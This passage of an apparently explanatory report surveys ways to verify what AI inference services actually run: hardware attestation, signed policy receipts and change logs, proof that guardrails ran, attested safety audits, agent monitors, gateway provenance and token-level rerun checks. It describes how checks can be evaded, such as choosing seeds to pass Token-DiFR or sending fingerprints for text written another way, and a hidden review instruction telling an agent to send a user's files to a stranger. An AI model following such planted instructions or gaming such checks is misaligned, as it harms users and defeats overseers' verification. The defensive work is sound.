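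A change that Apple announced in June 2026 partly answers that objection. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes running some requests in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. At least two independent vendors must vouch for the software on any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the system, to make it harder to slip in a tampered machine. It promised to publish all the programs and to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. The full protections were not in place at the start, and Apple planned to phase them in over a summer preview.

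Of the designs by large companies, Apple's gives outsiders the most to inspect. An inspector could look for steering or filtering rules in the published program for a particular date. Apple still decides which software its devices trust, so the log would show a change in policy without preventing it.

Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD's SEV-SNP with Google's own TPU accelerators and proprietary attestation. According to *OpenPcc*, the service encrypts requests all the way to the server, does not retain them and hides who sent them. Google had published neither the source code nor the compiled programs, so an outsider could at most confirm that the software had a particular measurement. *OpenPcc* is inconsistent about who vouches for the hardware. Its table lists that role as separate from running the service, but its text says that Google does both. The text seems more accurate for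 the TPUs, which Google designs, although AMD would still vouch for the processors.

In September 2026 Cohere launched an encrypted version of Model Vault, in which each business customer gets its own deployment of Cohere's models. The customer's software checks the processor and the GPU before it sends a request, and every response comes with a certificate that the customer's application can examine. Cohere publishes the expected measurements in signed releases. On Intel servers, customers can also ask Intel for proof that its attestation service was running unmodified code in TEEs.

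Cohere states that attestation proves which code is running but not that the code deserves trust. Its documentation describes the code as open source and reproducibly built, which would make it the most transparent commercial offering from a developer of proprietary models. At launch, however, Kerner reported that Cohere planned to release the full serving stack, not that it had done so. An investigator would want to rebuild a current version and compare its measurements with those in the attestation before relying on the claim.

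Even then, the evidence would cover only Cohere's stack. A bank that uses Model Vault to run a chatbot can put a hidden instruction at the start of every request, and Cohere's software would process it as part of the bank's encrypted input. The bank's own customers therefore couldn't use the evidence to check the bank, even though the bank could use it to verify Cohere.

Tinfoil has also extended attestation to its router, which runs in a separate TEE and checks each model server before forwarding a request. The table that links each model's name to its software is part of the router program, so the router's measurement covers it. Tinfoil can't redirect requests for one model to another without releasing a new router, which users' software would detect. This design would make it much harder for a reseller to swap models secretly, as some of the relays appear to have done.

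### The cost in speed

Slow performance used to be a good reason to avoid these techniques, and it still is for purely cryptographic methods. *OpenPcc* reports that THOR, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, produces about 0.2 tokens per second. TEEs are far faster because the chips compute on decrypted data inside the protected area.

*OpenPcc* measured the slowdown from confidential mode on a single server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and one H100, running Llama 3 8B at 16-bit precision. The baseline used the same gateway and serving software without confidential mode. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size (the number of requests processed together), confidential mode increased the wait for the first token by a median of 6.73% and reduced the generation speed of the remaining tokens by a median of 3.78%. The wait grew most, by 28.9%, for single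 requests of 32 tokens, which need so little computation that fixed overhead dominates. It grew by less than 1% for the largest combination, 64 requests of 1,024 tokens. The user's software ran on the same physical server, so these figures exclude ordinary network delays.

Producing a fresh attestation took much longer, about 2.0 seconds, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start. OpenPcc avoids paying that cost on every request by reusing a token for up to five minutes. If $N$ requests share a token, the average cost in milliseconds is

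$$\frac{2032}{N} + 1.53$$

where 1.53 ms is the time that the user's software needs for its checks. At the prototype's speed of 88 tokens per second, one continuous stream of 128-token answers amounts to about 200 requests in five minutes, which brings the average to roughly 12 ms. On a busy server it would be lower still. A regulator who wanted fresh evidence for every single answer would have to pay the full two seconds or find a cheaper method.

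NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, has published its own figures for a much larger model. It ran Qwen3.5-397B, at 8-bit precision, on an HGX B300 system with Intel TDX. Confidential mode reduced the number of tokens produced per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%. The smallest loss came with prompts of 8,192 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests, and the largest with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 128 requests. NVIDIA attributes the losses mainly to the extra work of encrypting each job that the processor sends to the GPU, which slows small jobs proportionally more.

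NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of the unprotected system, which describes a good case. Its results also omit the wait for the first token, where *OpenPcc* found the larger slowdown, although NVIDIA lists that wait among the things it measured. Still, the two sets of results agree well enough on throughput that a provider rejecting attestation because of its performance overhead would need to show why its own service differs. The engineering effort and the need for enough of the right chips are better objections.

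### Who offers attested inference in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to make attested inference generally available through their main model APIs. In May, Ansari found no such offer from these three or from AWS. OpenAI has since come closest to offering it.

On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of business customers had begun testing a service called Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service processes prompts in TEEs whose security customers should be able to verify. OpenAI labels the service an alpha and has set no date for general release. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the participating customers or the price. It is therefore unknown whether the evidence offered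 to customers will cover system prompts and filters, or only the privacy of the data.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep eligible customers' prompts and answers after processing them. It also describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across many requests and give OpenAI staff only the type of problem and its severity. These are commitments about how the company handles data, not attestation, so a customer who relies on them alone still has to take OpenAI's word for what ran.

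Anthropic has taken a different approach with its strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that business customers had to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that by late November Anthropic was testing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitors for misuse while customers keep their own data.

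The largest working systems serve their owners' consumer products. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, lists Apple, Google and Meta as running such systems in production. Meta's system handles AI features in WhatsApp. Google Cloud also gives developers a software kit for building their own services that send encrypted prompts over an attested connection.

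Developers who want an attested API today can use Cohere's vault or a smaller provider such as Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Venice or Phala. Most of the smaller providers serve open models. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a check that customers run on their own machines, so they don't have to rely on Phala to verify itself. The market is tiny. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) estimated in November that providers using TEEs carried at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day.

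## Declaring an inference policy and proving that it ran

Attestation identifies the software a server has loaded, but an inference policy is mostly text and settings, which an operator can edit several times a day without changing the software. To show that a declared policy shaped a particular answer, the operator must describe the policy in a form that others can check, record when it changes, and link each answer to the version that produced it. Researchers have prototyped much of this, but each prototype covers only part of the problem.

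### The deployment manifest and the signed record

Camargo proposes a deployment manifest, a list of hashes that together identify a served system:

$$M = \{H(\theta),\ H(x_{\text{sys}}),\ H(G),\ H(A),\ H(I),\ H(S)\}$$

The hashes in the manifest cover the weights $\theta$, the system prompt $x_{\text{sys}}$, the retrieval system $G$, activation steering $A$, the logit policy $I$ and the sampler's settings $S$. The contents can stay secret, and an auditor who tested the system in March could still use the manifest in June to check whether the provider had changed any of these parts.

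Camargo also sketches a signed record of what is running at a given time:

$$R = \text{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta),\ H(I),\ H(S),\ H(C),\ t\big)$$

Here $I$ is broader than in the manifest, and $K$ is the signing key.

| Field | What it identifies | A change that would alter it |
|---|---|---|
| $H(\theta)$ | The exact file of weights | The provider swaps in a quantized copy |
| $H(I)$ | The active rules for steering, logits and filtering | The operator adds 0.69 to product B's logit |
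| $H(S)$ | The sampler's settings | Top-p falls from 0.95 to 0.7 |
| $H(C)$ | The measured serving code | An engineer rewrites the sampling code |
| $t$ | A timestamp, or a period in which the configuration held | A new period begins |

The code's hash, $H(C)$, is easy to overlook. Anthropic's 2025 sampler bug was in the software and did not affect the weights, so $H(C)$ is probably the only field that would have changed.

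Camargo's description of the record leaves out the system prompt and retrieval, the manifest leaves out filters, serving code and time, and neither includes the router. A regulator would want everything in both, plus the routing rule.

Plain hashes would also reveal some of the secrets they are supposed to protect. If temperature runs from 0 to 2 and top-p from 0.01 to 1, both in steps of 0.01, there are only about 20,000 combinations. A laptop could hash them all in under a second and find the one that matches. Operators should therefore publish commitments, which combine the secret with a long random string before hashing.

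How much the record proves depends on who controls the signing key. If the provider keeps the key on an ordinary server, the record is a claim that the provider can't later deny making but that could still be false. The evidence is stronger if the serving program generates the key inside a TEE and the hardware report includes the matching public key, because only the measured program could then have signed the record.

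This arrangement also addresses the complaint that attesting every answer is slow. The hardware attests the key once, and the provider can then sign any number of records with it. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) measured about 4 milliseconds for a hardware attestation and 0.1 milliseconds for a signature with such a key in *KNOX*, a system for supervising AI agents. A fresh attestation in the *OpenPcc* prototype took about two seconds.

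Camargo's record still doesn't refer to any particular answer. A provider that ran two configurations at once could truthfully sign a record for each and show customers whichever one looked better. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) closes this gap by signing a single hash of the system prompt $\pi$, the committed inputs $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, the attested model $\sigma_{M}$ and the output $y$:

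$$\sigma_{\text{inf}} = \text{Sign}\big(h(\pi,\ \sigma_{\text{in}},\ \sigma_{M},\ y)\big)$$

If anyone changes any of the four, the signature is no longer valid. A signed record that covers a specific request and answer in this way is called a receipt.

An operator can record its policy in a receipt by building the policy into the measured software, but then every edit to the prompt produces a new measurement and requires a restart. Alternatively, the measured program can load the policy from a separate file, hash it and put the hash in each receipt, which suits prompts that change weekly. This works only if no unmeasured component can change the output afterwards, because the receipt would still be genuine but would omit that change.

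### Policies that vary by user

A logit adjustment can depend on who the user is. In one of Camargo's illustrations, the steering is weak for people whose profiles suggest they would resist a message and strong for people who seem receptive. No fixed text can describe what such a service does. The provider could hash the adjustment it made for each user, but an auditor could not learn the underlying rule from a million unrelated hashes.

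The operator can instead declare the policy as a program and name the inputs it reads. Suppose the provider in the running example favours product B only for some customers:

$$\lambda s(B) = \begin{cases} 0.69 & \text{if the account is a small business and B is on the sponsor list} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program has the same hash for everybody. Its inputs are the account type and the sponsor list, and each receipt commits to the values the program used. A large company would get the unadjusted model, which recommends B 35% of the time, while a small business would see B recommended 52% of the time. Their receipts would share a program hash and differ in one input. An auditor with access to the program could run it on both sets of values and confirm the adjustments.

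Naming the inputs also helps people who test from outside, because the consumer agency would know which kinds of account to create.

The list of inputs must be complete. If the program fetched the sponsor list from another server and the receipts left it out, the operator could replace B with C without changing any hash. Reading the code is the obvious way to find such gaps. When an input is itself the output of a model, such as an estimate of how persuadable a user is, that model needs a hash too.

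### A log of changes, and an answer at 14:05

A transparency log can record policy changes as well as software releases. In its simplest form each entry includes a hash of everything before it:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the hash of entry $i$'s contents and $c_i$ is the log's value at entry $i$. Duddu and colleagues use this formula to record the actions of an AI agent, and it works just as well for edits to a system prompt. If an operator rewrites entry 30, every later value changes, and anyone who saved the value at entry 41 can detect the change.

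The chain doesn't stop an operator from showing one log to customers and another to the auditor, so outsiders need to compare the latest values they have seen. It also doesn't force the operator to record every change. Receipts can help reveal omissions, because a receipt containing a policy hash missing from the log is evidence of an unrecorded policy.

Current measures are more modest. *Silent Updates* (2026) presents a scorecard that rates providers on whether customers can pin a version that won't silently change, whether responses include a version identifier, and whether a changelog covers changes to refusals and safety filters. These criteria concern what a provider discloses, so a provider could get full marks and still publish an inaccurate changelog.

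*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends a prompt registry for agents at financial institutions. The institution hashes each approved system prompt and checks the running prompt against that hash at every call. A mismatch raises an alert and suspends the agent until someone reviews the change. Such a registry could have caught an unapproved edit like the one an employee made to Grok's system prompt in February 2025, provided that the employee could not also edit the registry. It protects a firm from its own mistakes, but gives outsiders no evidence unless the firm publishes the registry.

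For example, a provider that keeps a policy log and issues receipts changes its system prompt at 14:00. Entry 41 in the log contains the old policy's hash, which begins 7c1e. The new entry 42 contains the new policy's hash, which begins b92f, and a start time of 14:00. At 14:05 a customer receives an answer with a receipt that contains the old hash. The receipt's signature is valid, and the receipt matches the request, the answer and a random number that the customer sent.

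The auditor can conclude that the old policy produced this answer and that the service had not finished switching at 14:00, but not that anybody lied. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, describe an ordinary cause. When an operator replaces a running program, new requests go to the replacement while the old program finishes those it already has, using their original keys. If this customer sent a long task at 13:59, the auditor should expect this receipt.

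If the request arrived at 14:04, some server was still accepting work under the old policy. The cause could be a slow rollout, a forgotten machine or a deliberate exception. One receipt isn't enough to tell which, but several hundred might be. If old-policy receipts stop by 14:20, that suggests a slow rollout. If they continue for a week, and only for accounts in one country, the country is an input that the operator should have declared.

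The provider could settle much of this in advance by logging an end time as well as a start time for each policy. If entry 42 gave 14:15 as the old policy's end time, a request accepted under 7c1e at 14:20 would breach the declaration whatever the reason. A receipt from 13:55 with the new hash would be more worrying, because it would mean the provider had used the new policy before disclosing it.

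These comparisons depend on clocks, which the operator may control. The customer's random number shows that the program signed after the customer sent that number. If the program also copies the log's latest value into each receipt, a receipt containing $c_{42}$ must have been created after entry 42, whatever its timestamp.

### Proving that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a working proof that part of an inference policy ran. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or use of tools. In the paper's scenario, a developer claims to run a well-known open-source guardrail but may have switched it off or altered it, and doesn't want to reveal the agent itself.

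They put the guardrail inside a wrapper program, which passes every message to and from the agent. The wrapper's source code is public. A TEE loads and measures the wrapper, and only then does the developer add the private agent, as secret data that the measurement doesn't cover. For each request $x$ and response $r$, the wrapper asks the hardware for a new attestation containing

$$d = H(x \,\|\, r)$$

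The user computes the expected measurement from the public code and $d$ from the conversation. If both match the attested values, the guardrail ran on that exchange. The user learns nothing about the agent's instructions.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and let users request the proof in a Telegram chat. To test it, they tampered with a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in 100 more, and verification detected every change.

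Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses take 25% to 38% longer. In one test, an average response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. These figures are rough because the model ran behind an outside API and response times varied widely. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The enclave needed a server that cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small one that would otherwise have been enough.

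The guardrail worked much less well than the proof. On a set of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of error on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56. A user could therefore have a valid proof that the filter ran even though it missed unsafe content. A developer can also study the open-source guardrail to find ways past it.

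This implementation leaves a further gap in the proof because Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each text to it through OpenRouter and acted on the reply, so the attestation covers the call but not the weights that produced the reply. Given how often some resellers appear to substitute models, a cautious user would want the guardrail's model inside the enclave too.

### Tying a safety test to the model that answers

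A provider can pass a safety test with one model and serve another. The usual remedy is to give an auditor access to the system, but the provider may not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor may not want to reveal the test questions in case the provider trains on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) keeps both secret by running the test in a TEE.

After the enclave proves it is running a public software image, the provider sends it the encrypted model and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sealed-off area and releases a single result. The hardware signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the statement then goes into a transparency log.

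When the provider later offers the model to the public, another enclave downloads the statement from the log. It hashes the model the provider loads and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement. Otherwise it answers questions, and every answer comes with an attestation covering the model, the user's prompt, the response and the test result. A user who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good score can take that attestation to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

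An optional preparation step weakens the link between the model tested and the model served. The enclave can compress a large model and certify that the small version came from it. The provider may then test the small version and serve the large one, assuming that one approximates the other. In the prototype, Llama 3.1 8B answered 51.4% of questions correctly on the MMLU exam when rounded to 4 bits, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version. Capabilities that matter for safety might differ by more or less than this, and the certificate doesn't measure the difference.

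The score is also tied to the weights rather than the whole serving stack, because the signed test statement doesn't require the public service to use the same system prompt or sampler as the test. To test a served system in Camargo's sense, the auditor would have to add the rest of the manifest to the statement.

The prototype was slow because Nitro Enclaves had no access to a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for an ordinary GPU server. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues report, $5.80 against $0.12 for 100,000 tokens, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU server. The 21.7-fold cost difference given in their introduction is between an unprotected processor and the GPU. They expected GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and later measurements from *OpenPcc* and NVIDIA suggest it would be lower still.

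*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses such a GPU and extends the idea to a model's whole history. It defines a signed statement for each kind of operation, including training, fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and answering a question. Each statement covers the hashes of the operation's inputs and outputs, along with the GPU's attestation. For a chat, the statement covers the question, the response, the model, the tokenizer and the conversation so far.

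The statements can form a chain because the output of one operation can be the input to another. Suppose one statement shows that fine-tuning on a certain dataset produced model M, another shows that M scored 70% on a safety test, and a third shows that M generated a particular answer. Because the hash of M appears in all three, a verifier can trace the answer back to the test and the training data without seeing the weights or the dataset.

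On a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, a session of 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B took 256 seconds with the extra measurements and 227 seconds in the same TEE without them. Across three models, the measurements added 4% to 13% to the time taken without them. Chantasantitam and colleagues report 4% to 11% because they divide the added time by the total time with measurements.

That choice matters more in their test without a continuing session. They report an overhead of 46% to 66% there, but the test took 1.8 to 3 times as long as it did without measurement. Hashing the model's weights accounted for almost all of the extra time, about 27 seconds for Llama's 15 gigabytes, while producing the attestation took about one second. A service that hashed the weights once, when it loaded them into protected memory, would not have to repeat the hashing for every customer.

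### Attested limits on agents

An agent that sends emails and runs commands needs a policy that covers its actions as well as its words. Duddu and colleagues designed KNOX for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. KNOX derives a new policy from each user's prompt, so no fixed text could describe them all.

A planning model reads the prompt before the agent has seen any outside material. It writes a manifest listing the tools the agent should use, in order and with their exact parameters. The manifest also lists the system calls (requests to the operating system) that those tools need, the applicable law and the conditions for stopping. The TEE signs a statement linking the manifest to the prompt and the other inputs. A program called the reference monitor then compares each proposed action with the manifest, blocks anything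 that doesn't match and adds the decision to the hash chain. One hardware attestation covers the whole record.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise product reviews and email them to a colleague. One review contains hidden text telling the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. The manifest doesn't include this step, so the monitor blocks it. In tests with three models as agents, the monitor stopped every attempt to make an unplanned tool call. It was less effective against forbidden system calls, because a compromised tool can make them without the monitor detecting them. Of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74, and operating system restrictions prevented the rest.

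The legal check is harder because whether a hospital's agent may send a patient's lab results depends on who receives them and why. An insurer handling payment is different from a marketing company. KNOX gives another language model the text of the EU's data protection regulation or the American health privacy law and asks it to judge. The monitor blocked every non-compliant disclosure by two agents but only 81.8% of those by the third, Gemma 3 12B. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of the compliant ones. These percentages may rest on few cases, because each pool had at most 75 and the test counted only those in which the agent tried to disclose something.

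The extra work added less than 1% to the running time in every test. That figure excludes the TEE's own overhead, and the tools returned placeholder responses, so it may not hold for real applications. The hardware attestation covers the list of permitted system calls but doesn't directly prove that the operating system installed the matching restrictions. Duddu and colleagues say that measuring the installed restrictions would fix this.

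Exact matching would be a nuisance in a live product, because the monitor would stop an agent that reasonably departs from its plan, for example by looking elsewhere for a missing file. This is tolerable in a sandbox, where the regulator mainly wants to know how often an agent departs from its instructions and can set a maximum rate for approval.

### Evidence that crosses several firms

A request often passes through an integrator, a gateway and a provider, and each may change it. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) makes the least demanding proposal, a route receipt that would show the model the user requested, the model that answered, and whether a fallback or safety measure took effect. The provider could generalise or remove sensitive details, but would have to state in the receipt that it had done so and why. Such a receipt would have helped customers who could not tell which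 model their request had reached, but it would not show what happened to the request's text.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) fills that gap with signatures and no special hardware. The customer's software hashes the request together with a random number to get a request commitment. Any firm that rewrites the request signs a small statement containing the commitments before and after its change and a label for the kind of change. The firm that signs the final attestation includes all these statements in it, along with the effective request commitment, which covers the request as finally rewritten.

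In the accounting-software example, the customer's question has commitment $r_0$. The integrator adds a hidden instruction to mention B first, and the gateway then translates a setting into the provider's format:

$$r_0 \xrightarrow{\ \text{integrator}\ } r_1 \xrightarrow{\ \text{gateway}\ } r_2$$

The customer can check that the chain starts at $r_0$ and ends at the effective request. The chain identifies the two firms that changed the question but doesn't reveal what they wrote. An investigator could order the integrator to produce its version and the random number, then hash them. If the result is $r_1$, the integrator has produced the text it passed on, including the hidden instruction, rather than a more innocent substitute.

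The customer chooses which parts of the request the commitment covers. If it covers only the model's name and the temperature, an intermediary can rewrite the question without changing the commitment. The customer can also commit to leaving out specific fields. If the customer lists the field for adjusting token probabilities as absent and a gateway adds it, the commitment will no longer match the request.

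AEX treats answers similarly. Since they usually arrive in pieces, it hashes each piece into a chain that begins with the request commitments $r$ and $e$, where $e$ is the effective one. Leaving out some fixed labels, the chain is

$$k_0 = H(r \,\|\, e), \qquad k_i = H\big(k_{i-1} \,\|\, H(i \,\|\, \text{piece}_i)\big)$$

The signer signs the last value, which would be different if any piece were missing, altered, reordered or taken from the answer to another request. If a gateway edits the answer, for instance to remove personal data, it adds a signed statement linking the original to the edited version.

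Guan's prototype passed its 60 tests and took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds to verify an answer, but it ran on one machine with a simulated model. The larger limitation is that each statement can be trusted only if its signer is honest. A provider could add another hidden prompt after the effective request and still sign the statement, and Guan says AEX doesn't rule this out.

Wang and Tian reduce the need to trust the gateway by moving the sensitive part of it into a TEE. The operator's ordinary servers handle accounts and forward encrypted traffic, while an attested program inside the TEE reads the request, chooses the route and contacts the provider. Customers have reason to worry about gateways, since a study of 428 of them, cited by Wang and Tian, found malicious code inserted into the tool calls they returned.

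The customer sends a contract with each request. It lists the permitted providers and models, which of them the gateway may try first, which failures allow a switch, how many attempts the gateway may make and what prices apply. Suppose the contract names provider X, with provider Y as a fallback if X times out. If X times out and Y answers, the customer's software accepts the result. It rejects an answer from Y if the gateway never tried X, even though Y is on the list.

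After choosing the first route, the attested program converts the customer's request into the form the provider needs and hashes the result. Because the conversion follows a known rule, the customer's software can apply the same rule to its own copy of the request and compare hashes to check whether the gateway added anything. AEX would show a signed statement that the gateway had made a change, whereas here the customer can recompute the change independently.

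At the end, the program signs a close-out record listing every attempt, the number of tokens the provider reported, the expected charge and a hash of the complete answer. In one test, the researchers deleted a failed first attempt from the record and kept the successful fallback, and the customer's software rejected the altered record. Such a record would also make it harder for a gateway to bill for tokens that the provider never reported, but no harder for a provider to overcount. The operator can still withhold the record, which leaves the customer with an answer that the software will not confirm.

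On a single computer without a TEE, the whole procedure added 0.44 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time when requests came one at a time. It cut the gateway's peak capacity by about a fifth, from 13,500 requests per second to 10,650. A version on Nitro Enclaves completed 30 live requests to a model listed as gpt-5.5. Each of these requests had only one permitted route, so the fallback rules have run only against simulated providers.

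The record shows that the gateway requested gpt-5.5 and sent the right text. It can't show which weights or hidden instructions the provider then used, because the attestation doesn't cover the provider's systems. The provider would have to issue its own receipt from inside a TEE to extend the attestation that far. Ansari thinks companies could meet such a requirement by adapting their existing TEE infrastructure. Amazon, for example, already sells the Nitro Enclaves that three of these prototypes use.

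## Checking answers without trusted hardware

An attested receipt depends on secret keys and firmware that a chip maker controls. Other methods try to avoid relying on the chip maker. In some, a verifier repeats the computation on a trusted copy of the declared system, called a reference implementation. In others, the provider supplies a mathematical proof that it did the arithmetic correctly. Most of these methods need information that a black-box test doesn't, such as the weights or the sampler's seed, but they can check an answer token by token.

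### Why a rerun rarely gives the same answer

Sending the same request to the reference implementation and comparing the two answers is an unreliable check, because they often differ even when everybody is honest. Rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, the next number after 256 is 258, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 258. Chips usually add at higher precision, so the real discrepancies are much smaller, but a model does billions of additions for every token, and their order varies with the chip and the server's load.

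In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, other customers' tokens may also affect which subnetworks a request uses, because a busy subnetwork can fill up. Any of these differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and so change the rest of the answer. This is how one prompt gave 80 different outputs in the test that Karvonen and colleagues cite.

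Engineers can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware by writing software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that works this way, in which the model, chip architecture, prompt, seed and decoding settings fully determine the output. Anyone who disputes an answer can rerun the request and look for any difference, but they need the same kind of chip and the same software as the provider. Karvonen and colleagues expect real services to keep using a mixture of chips and software, so they designed a check that allows for rounding differences that occur even when the provider is honest.

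### Token-DiFR, step by step

Token-DiFR, a method from November 2025, relies on the fact that anyone with the seed can reproduce a serving engine's pseudorandom choice of token.

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the weights, the numerical precision, the sampler's settings and the seed.
2. The provider generates its answer in the ordinary way.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which gives it the logits at every position. Models process existing text about three to five times faster than they write new text.
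4. At each position, the verifier regenerates the Gumbel noise from the seed, adds it to the logits and finds the token that it would have chosen.
5. The verifier scores the provider's token by how far it falls short of that choice.
6. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

If $z$ is a logit, $g$ the noise, $T$ the temperature, $v$ the verifier's token and $c$ the token that the provider claims to have sampled, the score is

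$$\delta = \big(z(v) + T\,g(v)\big) - \big(z(c) + T\,g(c)\big)$$

Matching tokens score zero. If top-k or top-p should have excluded the provider's token, the score is infinite. The verifier therefore caps large scores so that a few don't dominate the average. An early mismatch doesn't invalidate the rest of the check, because at every position the verifier starts from the text the provider produced.

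Suppose the temperature is 1, product A has a logit of 2.0 and product B has 1.9, and the seed gives noise of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. The totals are 2.3 and 2.0, so an honest provider returns A. A provider that secretly adds 0.5 to B's logit gets 2.5 for B and returns B. The verifier's copy doesn't add the bonus, so it still gets 2.3 and 2.0, chooses A and records a gap of 0.3.

That one gap proves very little, so the verifier needs to find a pattern of gaps. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, gaps of 0.3 appeared at no more than about one token in a thousand. But when Karvonen and colleagues generated text with Qwen3-30B-A3B on one type of chip and checked it on another, about one token in a hundred had a gap above 0.6.

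In the running example, where the bonus for B is 0.69, the pattern would be fairly easy to see if the verifier looked only at the product names. The bonus raises B's share from 35% to 52%, so in 100 recommendations about 17 would name B where the verifier's copy names A or C. Only one or two would go the other way, because of rounding. If each recommendation sits in an answer of 300 tokens, however, those 17 mismatches are scattered among several hundred harmless ones and would hardly change the overall average. An investigator who suspects paid promotion should therefore score the product names separately.

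The seed has to come from the customer or a source the provider can't control. A provider that picks its own seeds could try several and keep the first one that makes an unmodified model recommend B. It would need about three attempts on average, and the answer would pass every step above.

### How well Token-DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer. They report that over 98% of tokens matched between honest providers and the verifier, although their figures show 97% for Qwen3-30B-A3B across different chips. Agreement alone is a weak signal, because between 76% and 85% of tokens still matched when the provider used the wrong seed. At most positions the model strongly prefers one token, so the noise makes no difference.

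Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty set-up scores worse than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit quantization, the AUC passed 0.999 within 300 tokens, less than a page of text. Finer changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 for an 8-bit key-value cache, where the model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens.

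The test was weakest at detecting small temperature changes. When the honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B included different chips, the test detected a change from 1.0 to 1.1 with an AUC of only 0.77, even with 10,000 tokens, and did no better than chance at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. The result also depends on which runs count as honest. The researchers left one widely used software library out of that model's main comparison because its rounding differences were about as large as those from 8-bit quantization of the cache.

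A simpler statistic, the average surprise of the tokens under the reference model, did detect the temperature change and needs no seed. But it is easy to fool. When the researchers served a 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature, its average surprise matched the original's, and the simpler test did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

Rare faults call for a different way of combining the scores. The researchers simulated a bug that picked one of the two most likely tokens at random 1% of the time. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could not detect it with the ordinary average, but they detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens by averaging only the very largest gaps.

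At temperature zero there is no noise to reproduce, so Token-DiFR needs no seed. In November 2025 the researchers used this to check five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. At Cerebras and DeepInfra, much of the difference probably came from an older chat template with an older system prompt. Token-DiFR had detected undeclared text in the context, but someone had to read the templates to find the cause.

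A dishonest provider could pass such a check by behaving honestly only at temperature zero. The researchers also didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. Verifying it would require the provider to record which tokens the large model accepted.

### Fingerprints of the forward pass

A quantized model and the original often choose the same token, so comparing tokens can miss the difference between them. Their activations differ slightly even when the tokens match. TOPLOC, an earlier method that Karvonen and colleagues compare with their own, records the positions and sizes of the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer. The verifier then runs the same text through the model and compares the resulting activations with the record.

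Activation-DiFR compares compressed activations. The provider and the verifier multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving distances. The verifier then measures how far apart the results are. The method doesn't need a shared sampling seed. It detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and it sent 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

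Neither method checks how the provider chose its tokens. A provider could write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards and send valid fingerprints. The hidden bonus for B would therefore pass. A steering vector or an undeclared system prompt would usually change the activations and fail. These methods suit a customer who worries about getting a cheaper model, because a provider that substituted one would still have to run the expensive model to produce the fingerprints.

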